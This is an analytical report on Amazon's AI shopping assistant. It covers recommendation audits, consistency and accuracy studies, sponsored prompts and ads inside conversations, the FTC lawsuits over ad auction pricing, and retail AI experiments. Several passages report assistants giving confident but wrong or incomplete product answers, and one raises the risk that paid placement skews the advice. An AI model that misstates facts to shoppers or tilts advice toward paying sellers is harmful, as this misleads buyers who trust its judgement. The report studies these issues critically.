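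The 6% is closer to the chance that any given listing on the page was recommended. About 7,570 picks appeared somewhere on the page, equal to 6.9% of the 110,000 listings. The rate was about 3% for listings outside the organic top ten, so a top-ten product was roughly seven times as likely to be recommended as another listing on the same page. The ratio is approximate because the 110,000 total is rounded and some products appear on a page as both an organic listing and an advertisement.

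Umbach's interpretation is milder than the headlines. He said in an interview with MerchantSpring's *The Third Shelf* that whatever puts a product in the organic top ten also makes the assistant more likely to recommend it, but that this is "not a guaranteed ticket".

### Whether advertising on the results page helps

MerchantSpring also concludes that paid products are underrepresented in the assistant's answers, because sponsored listings made up 20.7% of the results pages but only about 14% of the assistant's picks had a sponsored listing.

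This comparison is flawed because 40.9% of the picks were not on the results page and so could not have had a sponsored listing there. Among the picks that were on the page, about 24% were advertised (14.3 out of 59.1), which is slightly more than 20.7%. The difference is too small to mean much, particularly as one percentage counts products and the other counts listings. But with this correction, the comparison is no longer evidence that the assistant avoids products whose sellers advertise.

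The audit better supports the narrower claim that buying a place on the results page is not enough to get a product recommended. Very few of the assistant's picks appeared on the page only as advertisements. Umbach points out that advertising may still help indirectly, since it can raise sales, which can raise a product's rank and perhaps its chance of being recommended. The auditors saw few of the advertisements that Amazon sells inside the conversation.

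### What could link rank and recommendations

The assistant's recommendations may overlap with search results because it still draws on them, as Rufus did in 2024. But the same factors could also influence both, so the overlap alone does not show that the assistant uses search results. For example, a mattress with strong sales and thousands of good reviews might do well in the rankings and in the assistant's answers even if neither system had access to the other.

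A small test from November 2026 shows that an assistant does not need Amazon's rankings to find popular products. Le Recul's French review *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026) reports that the analytics firm SmartScout asked several assistants about eight product categories. Amazon's assistant named 13 of the 24 best-selling brands. ChatGPT also named 13, although Amazon blocks the programs ChatGPT uses to read web pages, and Gemini named fewer. The test covered an average of three brands per category, which is too few to rank the assistants. It also counted brands rather than products, so two assistants could name the same brand and recommend different products.

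Separating the two explanations would take an experiment in which a product's rank changed while its sales, reviews and description stayed the same. Amazon could easily run one, but outsiders can't set a product's rank, and the usual ways of raising it, such as advertising or a lower price, also affect sales.

If the assistant reads the search results, anything a seller does to raise a product's rank should also help get it recommended. If sales and reviews drive both rank and recommendations, a trick that improves only rank would not affect recommendations. Autopilot's data fit either explanation.

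### What the recommended products have in common

Umbach said that every product the assistant recommended was in stock and had an average rating of at least 4.0 out of 5. Most listings also showed recent sales, such as "bought 50 times last month", and had fairly complete titles and descriptions.

An earlier study, by Amalytix in November 2024, found much the same. It analysed more than 1,300 products that Rufus had recommended for 500 popular US search terms. According to PPC Land, almost none had a rating below 4.0. The median rating was 4.5, and the median number of reviews was 2,991. Amazon shipped 94.2% of the products from its own warehouses, and 98.4% were in stock.

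Traits like these are hard to interpret without the same figures for the products that the assistant didn't recommend. If nearly every mattress on the first page of results is in stock and rated above 4.0, picks with those traits don't show that the assistant selects for them. The rating threshold is the most likely to reflect a real rule. If even 2% of the products available to the assistant were rated below it, 12,810 picks made without regard to ratings would have included about 250 of them, and Umbach reports none. The assistant may apply a cut-off itself or choose from a pool that other software has already filtered.

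The missing baseline also makes it hard to tell whether Rufus favours Amazon Basics, the company's own brand, which made up only 0.6% of the products in Amalytix's sample. The brand is a small part of a huge catalogue and sells nothing in many categories, so 0.6% could be more or less than an unbiased share, depending on how often its products were a plausible answer. PPC Land takes the figure as evidence against the common suspicion that Rufus favours Amazon's goods.

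### What an audit from one account can show

Autopilot has a commercial interest in the result. Umbach concludes that brands cannot "simply buy or rank their way" into the assistant's answers and need richer product data instead, and Autopilot sells that kind of work to brands that want the assistant to recommend their products. This is no reason to doubt the audit's counts, but it is a reason to separate them from the advice, which the audit did not test. Umbach himself described the evidence on product data as statistically "softer".

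The wording of the queries is a bigger problem. The auditors asked the assistant for the best queen mattress but searched only for "queen mattress". Someone who types the shorter phrase may want a cheap mattress, a well-known brand or just an idea of the prices, and a good results page has to serve all these shoppers. The word "best" could therefore explain part of the gap between the two lists. The auditors could have measured its effect by also searching for "best queen mattress", or by asking the assistant to list some queen mattresses.

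All the answers also came from one account. Amazon personalises the assistant's answers, so another customer might have received different picks, with the largest differences probably in categories such as clothing. The audit may have given the account an unusual history, since few real customers ask about nearly 2,000 types of product within a few weeks.

The auditors also typed their questions into the assistant's own box on the results page, and it is unknown whether the main search bar would have produced the same picks. A short, plain search like "queen mattress" normally still leads to a list of products. The audit therefore measures what the assistant recommends to people who ask it, which may be quite different from what most people who search for a mattress now see.

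### How much recommendations change when someone asks again

Autopilot asked each question once. Before the main run, it repeated five to ten queries on different days, and Umbach said the results were reasonably consistent but gave no figures. Other assistants have been less consistent. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results, and found that the recommended products often changed when it repeated a question.

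The researchers took 117 requests for product recommendations from large collections of real chatbot conversations. In September 2026 they submitted each request three times under five conditions. Three conditions used consumer versions, and two used the programming interfaces that OpenAI and Google offer developers. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. They used logged-out sessions, with a fresh browser profile each time for ChatGPT and Gemini, so personal history should not explain the variation between those two chatbots' answers.

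To compare two lists of products, A and B, they divided the number of products on both lists by the number of different products across the two: J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Two lists of five products that share three contain seven different products in all, so they score 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Assistant | Average overlap between repeats | Equivalent for two lists of five |
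|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | 0.421 | About three products in common |
| Gemini | 0.287 | Slightly more than two |
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | Between one and two |

When ChatGPT was asked the same question more than once, its answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher than those in the table, because the method counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

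If Alexa for Shopping varies in a similar way, Autopilot's averages should still hold, because random differences largely cancel out over 1,963 queries. Conclusions about a single product would be much less reliable. MerchantSpring advises brands to check whether their bestsellers appear in the assistant's answers. A product may be missing from one answer by chance, so a brand would need to ask several times, preferably from several accounts.

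The three services also differed in how firmly they recommended products. ChatGPT used first-person phrases such as "my pick" in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. Figures that record only product names, such as those Autopilot published, don't distinguish a firm recommendation from a list of options.

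Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that the developer interfaces were a poor substitute for the consumer versions. When they sent the same question to both versions of ChatGPT within a fraction of a second, the answers shared an average of only 12% of their source websites. For Gemini the figure was 14.8%. This supports Autopilot's method of using the assistant as a shopper would, although it was slow. It also casts some doubt on commercial tools that estimate a brand's visibility on Amazon from simulated queries.

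The comparison with Amazon has limits. None of these services is a shop, and all of them draw on the open web, where their choice of sources varies widely. When asked the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared no source websites in 76.7% of cases. Amazon's assistant can rely on one catalogue, which may make its recommendations more stable. The researchers also collected the answers in the Netherlands, used mostly English questions, and left out very specific requests.

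### Five products in place of fifty

An answer contains far fewer products than a results page. Justin Leigh, chief executive of the consultancy Workflow Labs, estimated in April 2026 that Rufus had reduced the choice from about 50 results to roughly five named products. Leigh reviewed other people's published work and did not measure any answers himself, though PPC Land calls his work research. He also wrote before Amazon put the assistant in the search bar.

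Autopilot's data suggest the estimate is about right for a single answer. The search results pages in the study averaged 56 listings, and the assistant named 6.5 products per query, including those it added when the auditors asked for more.

Few shoppers gave all 50 products equal attention, and sales on Amazon are heavily concentrated in the first results. A shopper who used to look at the top eight mattresses and now reads about five has therefore lost much less choice than a drop from 50 to five implies. The assistant also named many products that the first page left out, so it can show shoppers mattresses they would not otherwise have seen.

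The effect on sellers depends on how much the answers vary between customers. If 100 shoppers ask for a queen mattress and all receive the same five picks, those five brands gain at the expense of other brands. If personalisation gives each shopper a different five, the assistant could spread attention over more brands than a standard results page does. Researchers who audit the assistant from only one account cannot tell which of these is happening.

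### How accurate the answers are

Early tests of Rufus found some obvious mistakes in its recommendations. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* reported in November 2024 that Rufus named some products that weren't the cheapest when asked for the cheapest, included products that weren't televisions among its suggestions for gaming televisions, and suggested marathon shoes that "no runner or coach would recommend". ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong* reached a similar conclusion, but it drew partly on the same post, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither gives an error rate, and Amazon has since added newer models.

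*Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post on 13 November 2026, cites more recent evidence from an internal Amazon document, which states that the company's AI search agent often gives inaccurate information. Le Recul quotes a passage from the document saying that many of Rufus's answers are wrong or incomplete and that customers lack the expertise to notice. Amazon replied that the document was an outdated draft and that the company's own data showed about 97% accuracy worldwide.

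The document was written to argue for a project to collect data on almost every product on sale anywhere, and evidence of the assistant's failings would strengthen that case. Amazon had an incentive to play down those failings when it answered Reuters. Its 97% accuracy figure is the closest thing to a public error rate for the assistant, but it came without a definition of accuracy or a description of the test.

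The two statements may be compatible. If 97% of individual facts are correct and errors are independent, the chance that an answer containing ten facts has no errors is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one such answer in four would contain a mistake. If the 97% refers to whole answers, three in 100 would contain a mistake. The distinction matters because a shopper comparing five mattresses on price, size and firmness reads at least 15 facts.

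General chatbots have similar problems. Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict. Most of what the chatbots wrote could still have been correct, because the figure counts questions rather than individual facts. Product.ai profits from doubts about chatbots, and it did not test Amazon's assistant.

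The assistant sometimes seems able to detect labeling errors that Amazon leaves in place. A Columbia University think tank led by Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, studied products with "Made in USA" labels. *Alexa, Sparky can spot fake 'made in USA' claims* (The News International, 2026) reports that Amazon's and Walmart's assistants could often tell when the label conflicted with other product information, but that neither company used this ability to police false claims. *Amazon and Walmart’s AI can spot fake ‘Made in USA’ labels* (Priyadarshini, 2026) adds that Amazon's assistant readily answered questions about products made in China but blocked similar questions about "Made in USA" claims. Amazon disputes the study's conclusions (News 12, *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle*, 2026).

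When Amazon launched the assistant in France, it promised to help shoppers find the right products at the best price. On 28 November 2026, the day after Black Friday, Le Recul compared Amazon's prices for five products with those of other shops, though it did not test the assistant itself. Two were cheaper elsewhere, two cost the same, and one was clearly cheaper on Amazon. Amazon had charged less for four of the five at some point in the previous 12 months, which a shopper could see in the assistant's price history.

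## How advertisements are sold inside the answers

Amazon sells advertising in Alexa for Shopping mainly through campaigns that sellers already run. If a company pays to appear when people search for "espresso machine", Amazon may also show its advertisement in a conversation about espresso machines, without the company asking for it.

### How sellers buy a sponsored listing

Amazon's basic search advertisement, Sponsored Products, promotes one product in search results or on product pages. Amazon Ads, the company's advertising business, describes it as self-service and charges advertisers for each click. Sponsored Brands is a larger format that shows a logo, a headline, a picture or video, and several products. It can also appear above the search results and on the homepage, according to Amazon Ads' *Your complete guide to Sponsored Brands*.

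An advertiser first chooses what to target, most commonly keywords, as Amazon Ads' *A simple guide to effective targeting with Sponsored Products* explains. An advertiser who targets "espresso machine" competes for a place when a shopper searches for those words. Advertisers can also target products, for instance to appear on the page of a rival machine. They then set a daily budget and a maximum price per click.

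Amazon described the auction in August 2026. Hundreds of thousands of advertisements may compete for one search. Software removes the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then scores each on a combination of its bid and its relevance, which includes how likely the shopper is to engage with the product. In 2024, about 92% of the Sponsored Products advertisements that Amazon selected did not have the highest bid. The winner's bid typically ranked about 128th.

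The price of a click depends on two reserve prices. A bid has to exceed the "hard reserve" to enter the auction. The "soft reserve" is Amazon's real-time estimate of what the ad placement is worth. The winner pays the soft reserve or their own bid, whichever is lower. If the winning bid is $0.75, the advertiser pays $0.70 when the soft reserve is $0.70, and $0.75 when it is $0.90.

Amazon calls this a form of second-price auction, in which the winner normally pays just enough to beat the next advertiser. But neither calculation Amazon describes uses the next advertiser's bid. US regulators are now suing Amazon over that difference.

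### Advertisements within a conversation

One of the two ad formats in Alexa for Shopping is an ordinary sponsored ad shown during a conversation. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who wants the best lamp for a child's room, to whom Amazon can show a sponsored lamp. Existing campaigns are eligible without extra setup.

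Amazon does not mention new text for these advertisements, so they probably reuse the picture, title and price from the existing campaign. A click presumably opens the product page and costs the advertiser money, as in search results.

Amazon says only that it matches campaigns to conversations by relevance, which leaves the method unclear. "The best lamp for my kid's room" contains the keyword "lamp", but a parent might ask for something to help a child who is afraid of the dark. A person would see that a night light is relevant, although the question contains none of the usual keywords. Sellers who chose keywords carefully to avoid paying for the wrong shoppers would want more detail. The guide also doesn't mention a way to keep a campaign in search results while opting out of conversations.

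### Sponsored prompts

The other format, the sponsored prompt, is a suggested question that appears with an advertisement in search results or on a product page. Kumar's *Amazon Sponsored Products & Brands AI Prompts* gives the example "Is this espresso machine good for small kitchens?" Clicking the question opens a conversation with the assistant, so a prompt can bring in shoppers who typed a keyword and hadn't planned to ask the assistant anything.

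Amazon's software writes both the question and the reply. According to Intentwise, which sells software to Amazon advertisers, it draws on the product page, the brand's pages in Amazon's store and the campaign's keywords. PPC Land reports that it also uses other sources. Sellers write much of this material, so if a maker calls its machine compact, the software may well give a favourable answer about small kitchens. Customer reviews could correct an exaggeration, but Amazon has not explained how much they count in these replies.

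The software also decides when to show a prompt. eStore Factory, an agency that works for Amazon sellers, says this happens when the shopper is browsing and close to a decision. Wheatley, in *Alexa for Shopping*, a guide from the advertising agency Tinuiti, adds that placement depends on relevance, past performance and bids, and that advertisers cannot pick the questions. They can turn off a single prompt or all of them, but otherwise their main influence over the wording is indirect, through the product page and the other material the software reads.

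Amazon introduced prompts on 11 November 2025 as a free test and enrolled advertisers by default. According to PPC Land, it began charging for clicks on 25 March 2026, seven weeks before Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus. Advertisers who took no action went from free prompts to paid ones.

| | Advertisement in a conversation | Sponsored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | In the assistant's conversation | In search results and on product pages |
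| Who writes the text | Probably the seller, in the existing campaign | Amazon's software |
| What triggers it | A relevant conversation | The software's estimate that product information would help the shopper |
| What a click opens | Probably the product page | A conversation with the assistant |
| What the advertiser pays for | Probably each click, as in search | Each click, since 25 March 2026 |
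| How Amazon labels it | No details in Amazon's guide | No details in Amazon's guide |
| Can the advertiser edit it? | Probably, by changing the campaign | Only indirectly |
| Can the advertiser opt out? | No separate option in Amazon's guide | Yes, from one prompt or all |

Trade guides sometimes confuse advertisements that open a conversation with those that appear during it. Wheatley, for example, describes sponsored prompts as products that appear inside a conversation, and still calls them a test. Amazon's own description is better because it separates the two formats.

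### What a continued conversation costs

Amazon Ads reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt keep talking to the assistant about the brand. It also says that adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands advertisement "drives a 6% increase in conversions", which most likely means purchases.

The 20% figure allows a rough estimate of cost. If a click costs $1 and every interaction is a paid click, 100 clicks cost $100. About 20 of those shoppers continue talking about the brand, so each continued conversation costs about $5. If one in four of those 20 bought the product and nobody else did, each sale would cost $20. Some of the other 80 shoppers may have bought it too, perhaps because the first reply had already told them what they wanted to know.

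A shopper might continue a conversation because the first answer was interesting or because it was vague, so continuing isn't always a good sign. Amazon does not define "interact" or "continue", and it does not give the number of shoppers or the dates.

Amazon does not explain how it obtained the 6% figure. The word "drives" implies that prompts caused the extra conversions. A test that randomly assigned prompts to some advertisements and not to others could show this. But if Amazon only compared advertisements that had prompts with those that didn't, the difference could come from which products got prompts. Its software probably adds prompts where they are likely to work, and those products might have sold more anyway.

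Even if the prompts caused the 6% increase, advertisers also need to know how many extra clicks they paid for. Suppose a campaign buys 1,000 clicks at $1 each and gets 100 orders, at $10 per order. A 6% increase would add six orders. If the prompts added 60 paid clicks, those orders would also cost $10 each, but if they added 100, the orders would cost nearly $17 each. The result could also date from the months when prompts were free, in which case the extra orders cost advertisers nothing.

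### Fewer places to sell

Amazon took in $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, including video and display advertisements as well as sponsored listings, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). An assistant that answers with a few products puts some of the search advertising revenue at risk. In Autopilot's audit, roughly 12 listings on a results page, or about a fifth, were sponsored. If an answer named five products and sold the same share of them, it would carry one advertisement.

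Amazon could make up the difference by selling more of the five, but the answer would then be less useful as advice. People who search for a mattress know that some listings are paid and can skip them, whereas those who ask which mattress is best are asking for a judgement. If they suspect that a brand has paid for the recommendation, they may doubt the unpaid picks as well. That would also hurt Amazon, which earns money on the products it sells and wants shoppers to return.

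Prompts avoid part of this problem because they appear on pages that already carry advertisements, so Amazon can sell them without taking a place among the assistant's picks. But the conflict still arises in the conversation, because after the shopper clicks, the assistant is answering a question about a product whose seller has just paid for that click. "Probably not, it's 40 centimetres wide" might be the most helpful reply about a small kitchen, but a seller whose prompt led to many such replies would have good reason to turn it off.

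It is also unknown whether payment can affect recommendations that Amazon does not present as advertisements. Amazon does not promise in its advertising guide that these recommendations are unaffected. Only about 2% of the picks in the audit were on the results page solely as advertisements, which is some reassurance, but the audit was not designed to test for an effect of payment.

Amazon responds to such concerns by saying that advertising helps shoppers discover products. It says its early search favoured items with many reviews, clicks and purchases, which hid newer and sometimes better products. In its example, shoppers searching for a USB power cable saw cables that had been popular for years, until advertising introduced them to portable chargers, which met the same need and then became popular. Amazon also cites research by the market research firm Kantar in which consumers rated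 Amazon's advertising the most useful and relevant.

The problem Amazon describes is real, and it may also affect the assistant's recommendations. The products that Rufus recommended in Amalytix's study typically had about 3,000 reviews, which a new product can't have. Buying an ad may be one of the few quick ways for its seller to get it into the answers.

The portable charger example is a weaker argument for advertising inside the assistant than in keyword search. A keyword search for a cable returned cables because that was what the shopper typed. But a shopper can tell the assistant that their phone keeps dying on long journeys, and it can suggest a portable charger without anyone paying for the placement. Selling places also doesn't particularly favour new products. Established brands can bid for the same places, often with larger budgets, and a relevance score that predicts clicks may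 favour names that shoppers already know. Amazon could also reserve some unpaid places for new products. Its argument supports showing shoppers something other than bestsellers more than it supports charging sellers to appear.

### What advertisers can measure

Advertisers can see more about prompts than outsiders can. A report in Amazon's advertising console lists each prompt, the product it promoted and how many times the prompt appeared (impressions). According to Intentwise, the report also includes clicks and purchases. For sponsored advertisements generally, Amazon provides the actual cost per click and the sales it attributes to them, and can send these figures to an advertiser's own systems every hour.

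The list of prompts is useful in itself because it shows which questions Amazon's software predicts shoppers will ask. Wheatley describes a beauty brand that got nearly 30% of its prompt impressions from one product. The leading prompts were specific questions, such as whether the brand sold a vegan lip balm. A seller can check whether the product page answers them.

Wheatley also reports that, for many brands, prompts at first had lower click and conversion rates than ordinary Sponsored Products advertisements. This is consistent with Amazon's 20%, which describes only the shoppers who interacted. If 100,000 shoppers saw a prompt and 0.2% clicked, 200 would click and about 40 would continue the conversation. Tinuiti advises clients to watch impressions in the meantime, but impressions mainly show how often Amazon chose to display the prompt, not whether it helped anyone.

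Attributed purchases can overstate a prompt's effect because they may include purchases shoppers would have made anyway. A shopper who asks whether an espresso machine fits a small kitchen is already interested in it and might have bought it without asking. To measure the sales a prompt caused, an advertiser would have to compare similar shoppers who did and did not see it. Any seller can run a cruder test by turning the prompt off for a few weeks, but changes in prices, season or competition during those weeks may also affect sales.

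None of the descriptions of the prompt report mentions the assistant's replies. An advertiser can learn that 200 people clicked a question about small kitchens, but perhaps not what the assistant told them. With an ordinary advertisement, the company knows what the customer was shown. It is also unclear whether Amazon reports clicks on advertisements within conversations separately from clicks on the same campaign's search listings. If it combines them, a seller can't tell which are worth the money.

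### What the labelling rules require

Amazon marks paid listings in its search results with the word "Sponsored". US law requires this kind of disclosure under the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on deceptive practices. In a 2015 policy statement on advertisements that resemble other content, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, said that an advertisement can be deceptive if its format misleads people about its commercial nature, even when every claim in it is true.

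FTC staff had given more specific advice in 2013, in letters to search engines, including shopping sites. They asked the companies to distinguish paid results with clear text labels and visual cues, and to disclose them aloud when results are spoken.

Amazon can follow this advice fairly easily for a sponsored lamp in a conversation by putting a label beside the product. Following it is harder for a sponsored prompt. Even if the suggested question is labeled, a shopper who clicks it gets a reply from the same assistant that gives unpaid advice, in the same window. The shopper may then ask several more questions, and by the third reply the label may have scrolled out of view. Someone who then asks whether another product would be better could reasonably expect a neutral answer.

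The FTC's test is what a reasonable consumer would understand from the whole presentation, which suggests that a label on the opening question might not always be enough. But both documents predate assistants like this and do not settle how much of a conversation one label covers. Labels also work only if people notice them, and researchers have tested whether they do in experiments with chatbots.

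In Germany, Austria and France, where Amazon launched the assistant in November 2026, European Union law is more explicit. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to show search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users recognise each advertisement as it appears, and to tell them on whose behalf it is shown and the main reasons they are seeing it, so a single-word label would not be enough. Amazon's guide to the two formats dates from June, so it does not show whether the company sells them in the European versions.

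### The FTC's cases against Amazon

On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon in federal court in Washington state over the price of its search advertisements. The FTC (2026) alleges that Amazon secretly inflated these prices through deceptive and unfair practices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The FTC says Amazon charged advertisers the wrong price* that the complaint covers seven years and more than a million brands and sellers.

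In an example from Amazon's training materials, reported in Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*, three sellers bid $0.75, $0.60 and $0.45 for a click. The highest bidder wins but pays about $0.61, just above the second-highest bid. Under that rule, a seller to whom a click is worth $0.75 can safely bid $0.75. If the winner has to pay the full bid, bidding $0.75 costs 14 cents more per click and leaves no profit, so a seller who knew that would bid less.

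The FTC alleges that Amazon charged winning Sponsored Products advertisers their own bid nearly 80% of the time. Amazon says this happens when the winning bid is below the soft reserve, its estimate of what the ad placement is worth. If both are right, the winning bid was below that estimate in about four out of five auctions. According to PPC Land, the complaint also cites internal documents in which Amazon employees called the later price adjustments unfair. Alaska joined the suit, and its Department of Law quotes the head of Amazon's advertising business as describing a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate".

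Amazon denies deceiving anyone. It points out that since 2018 the page where advertisers set their bids has described a bid as the maximum they could pay, and argues that the outdated training materials reached few people. Three courses that the FTC cited had 1,849 enrolments in total. However, a bid is also the maximum in a true second-price auction, so advertisers could not have learned from that description how often they would pay their full bid.

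Amazon's main defence is that advertisers respond to results, not to descriptions of an auction. Many use software that adjusts bids automatically, and on active campaigns 80% of bid changes came within a day of an earlier change. An advertiser who watches costs and sales closely can learn to bid less without knowing the auction's rules. But the 80% is a share of bid changes, not of advertisers, so a small number of heavily automated campaigns could have produced most of them while many small sellers set a bid and left it alone.

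Amazon reports that from 2019 to 2024, the average winning bid for Sponsored Products search advertisements fell by 50%, while the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation. It offers both figures as evidence that advertisers were not harmed. But if bids halved and prices did not fall, winning advertisers were paying roughly twice as large a share of their bids by 2024, as one would expect if Amazon had begun to charge more of them their full bid. This doesn't settle whether they were worse off, since Amazon also reports that a click became more likely to lead to a sale. The disagreement is partly about whether prices should have fallen along with the bids.

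The alleged overcharge totals $20 billion, according to TechSpot's *The FTC says Amazon secretly overcharged sellers by $20 billion* (2026). The states are seeking money as well as a change in conduct. Pennsylvania, for example, wants restitution, penalties and a court order against Amazon, according to its Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon for Deceptive Advertisement Sales*. The state also alleges that sellers passed the cost on to shoppers. Amazon replies that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices.

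The case is still at an early stage. In November 2026, Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reported newly revealed allegations, including that Amazon had raised some advertising prices by as much as 250% to bring in another $87 million worldwide. That sum is less than half a percent of $20 billion, so increases that large probably affected only a small part of the business.

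The outcome of the lawsuit could affect the assistant because Amazon sells prompts through Sponsored Products and Sponsored Brands campaigns, two of the formats at issue. Amazon has not said whether the soft reserve also sets the price of a click on a prompt. If it does, a ruling against that pricing could change what sellers pay for those clicks.

A separate FTC case, filed in September 2023, is closer to trial. It mainly concerns Amazon's treatment of sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. Invision, a trade magazine for opticians, reported that the original complaint also alleged that Amazon replaces organic results with paid ones. That allegation concerns what shoppers see more directly than the dispute over click prices. Amazon asked the judge on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page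 that urges the FTC to proceed.

*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides in the FTC's case against Amazon filed their answers to each other's requests on 25 November, with replies due on 23 December. Judge John Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. Amazon and the FTC were already arguing about that date in October because a related California trial may start later than planned, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. The trial will decide only whether Amazon broke the law. Courthouse News reports that the judge will consider remedies afterwards if it did.

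## What controlled experiments show

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on the AI answers in Amazon's search bar. Amazon has probably run its own, because large online shops routinely test changes on some of their customers, but it has released no results.

People who use a shopping assistant differ from people who don't. Fortune (2025) reported Amazon's claim that customers who use Rufus while shopping are 60% more likely to buy, but those customers may have been closer to buying anyway. Random assignment addresses this difference by making the two groups similar before the test begins.

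The closest experiments took place at another retailer, on Amazon before the change, or on websites that researchers built. They help show how shoppers respond to better search results, missing products or a persuasive chatbot. None provides a percentage that applies to Amazon's search bar, because the effect of an AI answer depends heavily on what the shopper would have seen instead. JD.com's live tests can't provide one either, because both of their groups used AI search.

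### Seven field experiments at a cross-border retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms, which added generative AI to a different part of its business in each one between September 2023 and June 2024. In each experiment, a random group got the AI version and everyone else got the usual service. Five of the experiments produced detailed sales data.

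| Use of AI | What the comparison group had | Sample | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers | +16.3% |
| Rewriting search queries | Basic translation of the query | 1,849,382 shoppers | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | The existing description, if any | 4,772,937 shoppers | +2.1% |
| Writing marketing notifications | Messages written by staff | 13,715,528 shoppers | +1.6%, not statistically significant |
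| Rewriting titles of Google advertisements | The sellers' titles | 1,244,016 products | −4.5%, not statistically significant |

The other two uses were disputing refund claims and translating customer service chats. The platform's own analysts reported a 15% higher success rate in the disputes and 5.2% higher customer satisfaction with the chats.

The query experiment is the closest to Amazon's search bar. It ran for nine days each in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages the platform's search had served poorly. The old software translated queries into English without interpreting them, while the AI inferred what the shopper meant and rewrote the query. With the AI, shoppers clicked on a larger share of the products they saw and looked at 1.5% fewer products before buying.

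Shoppers in the experiment still got an ordinary list of products. The result therefore supports understanding queries better, which Amazon's software also tries to do, but the experiment did not test putting written advice above or in place of the listings. The estimate is also rough, with a standard error that implies a range from almost nothing to nearly 6%. The gain could well be smaller in English, where Amazon's search had fewer problems to fix.

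The chatbot's higher figure, 16.3%, comes from a comparison with shoppers who had asked for help and been refused it. On Amazon, a shopper who gets no AI answer still gets a page of products, so 16.3% is a poor guide to what the search bar might add. In a further test, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. Shoppers who got the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who got only human staff, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

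The effect of AI-written product descriptions also depended on the length of the original description. AI text raised sales by 6.5% among English-language listings with descriptions of fewer than 50 words, but listings with longer descriptions showed no significant gain.

The advertising results were weaker. With AI, the platform sent about 2.7 million different notifications, compared with about 2,000 written by staff. Clicks rose by 3.1%, although only around 40% of the AI group received an AI-written message. The AI titles for Google advertisements got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own titles. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which had no special training for shopping advertisements, left out commercially important words.

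In the experiments that raised sales, more people bought something, but the average buyer did not spend noticeably more. Returns did not increase and ratings did not fall, which is some evidence against the worry that AI text leads people to make bad purchases. Shoppers with few past purchases on the platform gained the most, perhaps because regular customers already knew how to find things.

The evidence on sellers is much thinner. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. The chatbot and description experiments covered only goods that the platform sold itself, so they could not compare third-party sellers.

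Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive results added about $5 in sales per consumer per year. Roughly half of that comes from search, and that half assumes a nine-day gain in three poorly served languages would continue all year. The platform's managers had also chosen uses that looked promising. One of the researchers worked for the platform during the project and two consulted for it. These ties gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see but also make them less independent.

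### What a place on Amazon's results page is worth

An AI answer that pushes product listings down the page or replaces them changes the value of a listing's position. In *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, Yu (2024) measured that value before AI answers affected the listings. Yu collected the first page of results for 3,237 popular Amazon searches six times a day from May to early July 2022 and estimated each product's sales from its bestseller rank.

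Moving up one place was associated with 0.36% higher sales, or 1.7% for products already near the top. These figures come from regressions, not an experiment. Popular products rank high partly because they sell well, so Yu compared each product with itself within the same week and controlled for its recent sales. Without those adjustments, the figure for all products would have been 1.25%. Some of the remaining association could come from sales raising rank, for instance if a television programme raised a product's sales and its rank on the same day.

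Sponsored listings gave less established products a place near the top. Among the first eight products on a page, the sponsored ones had been on Amazon for about a year less than the organic ones, had about 56% fewer reviews and cost 16% more. Yu reports the difference in reviews as 83%, but this treats a difference of 0.829 in logarithms as a percentage. The comparison does not measure how many additional sales the sponsored products made from this exposure.

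To estimate what would happen if Amazon removed all sponsored listings, Yu built a model of how shoppers, sellers and Amazon respond to one another. If Amazon kept its commission at 15.6% of the price, shoppers' surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) would rise by 12.6% and sellers' profits by 14.1%. But the model predicts that Amazon would raise its commission to 20.3% to make up for lost advertising revenue. Shoppers' surplus would then be 4.3% lower than with sponsored listings, and sellers' profits 8.4% lower.

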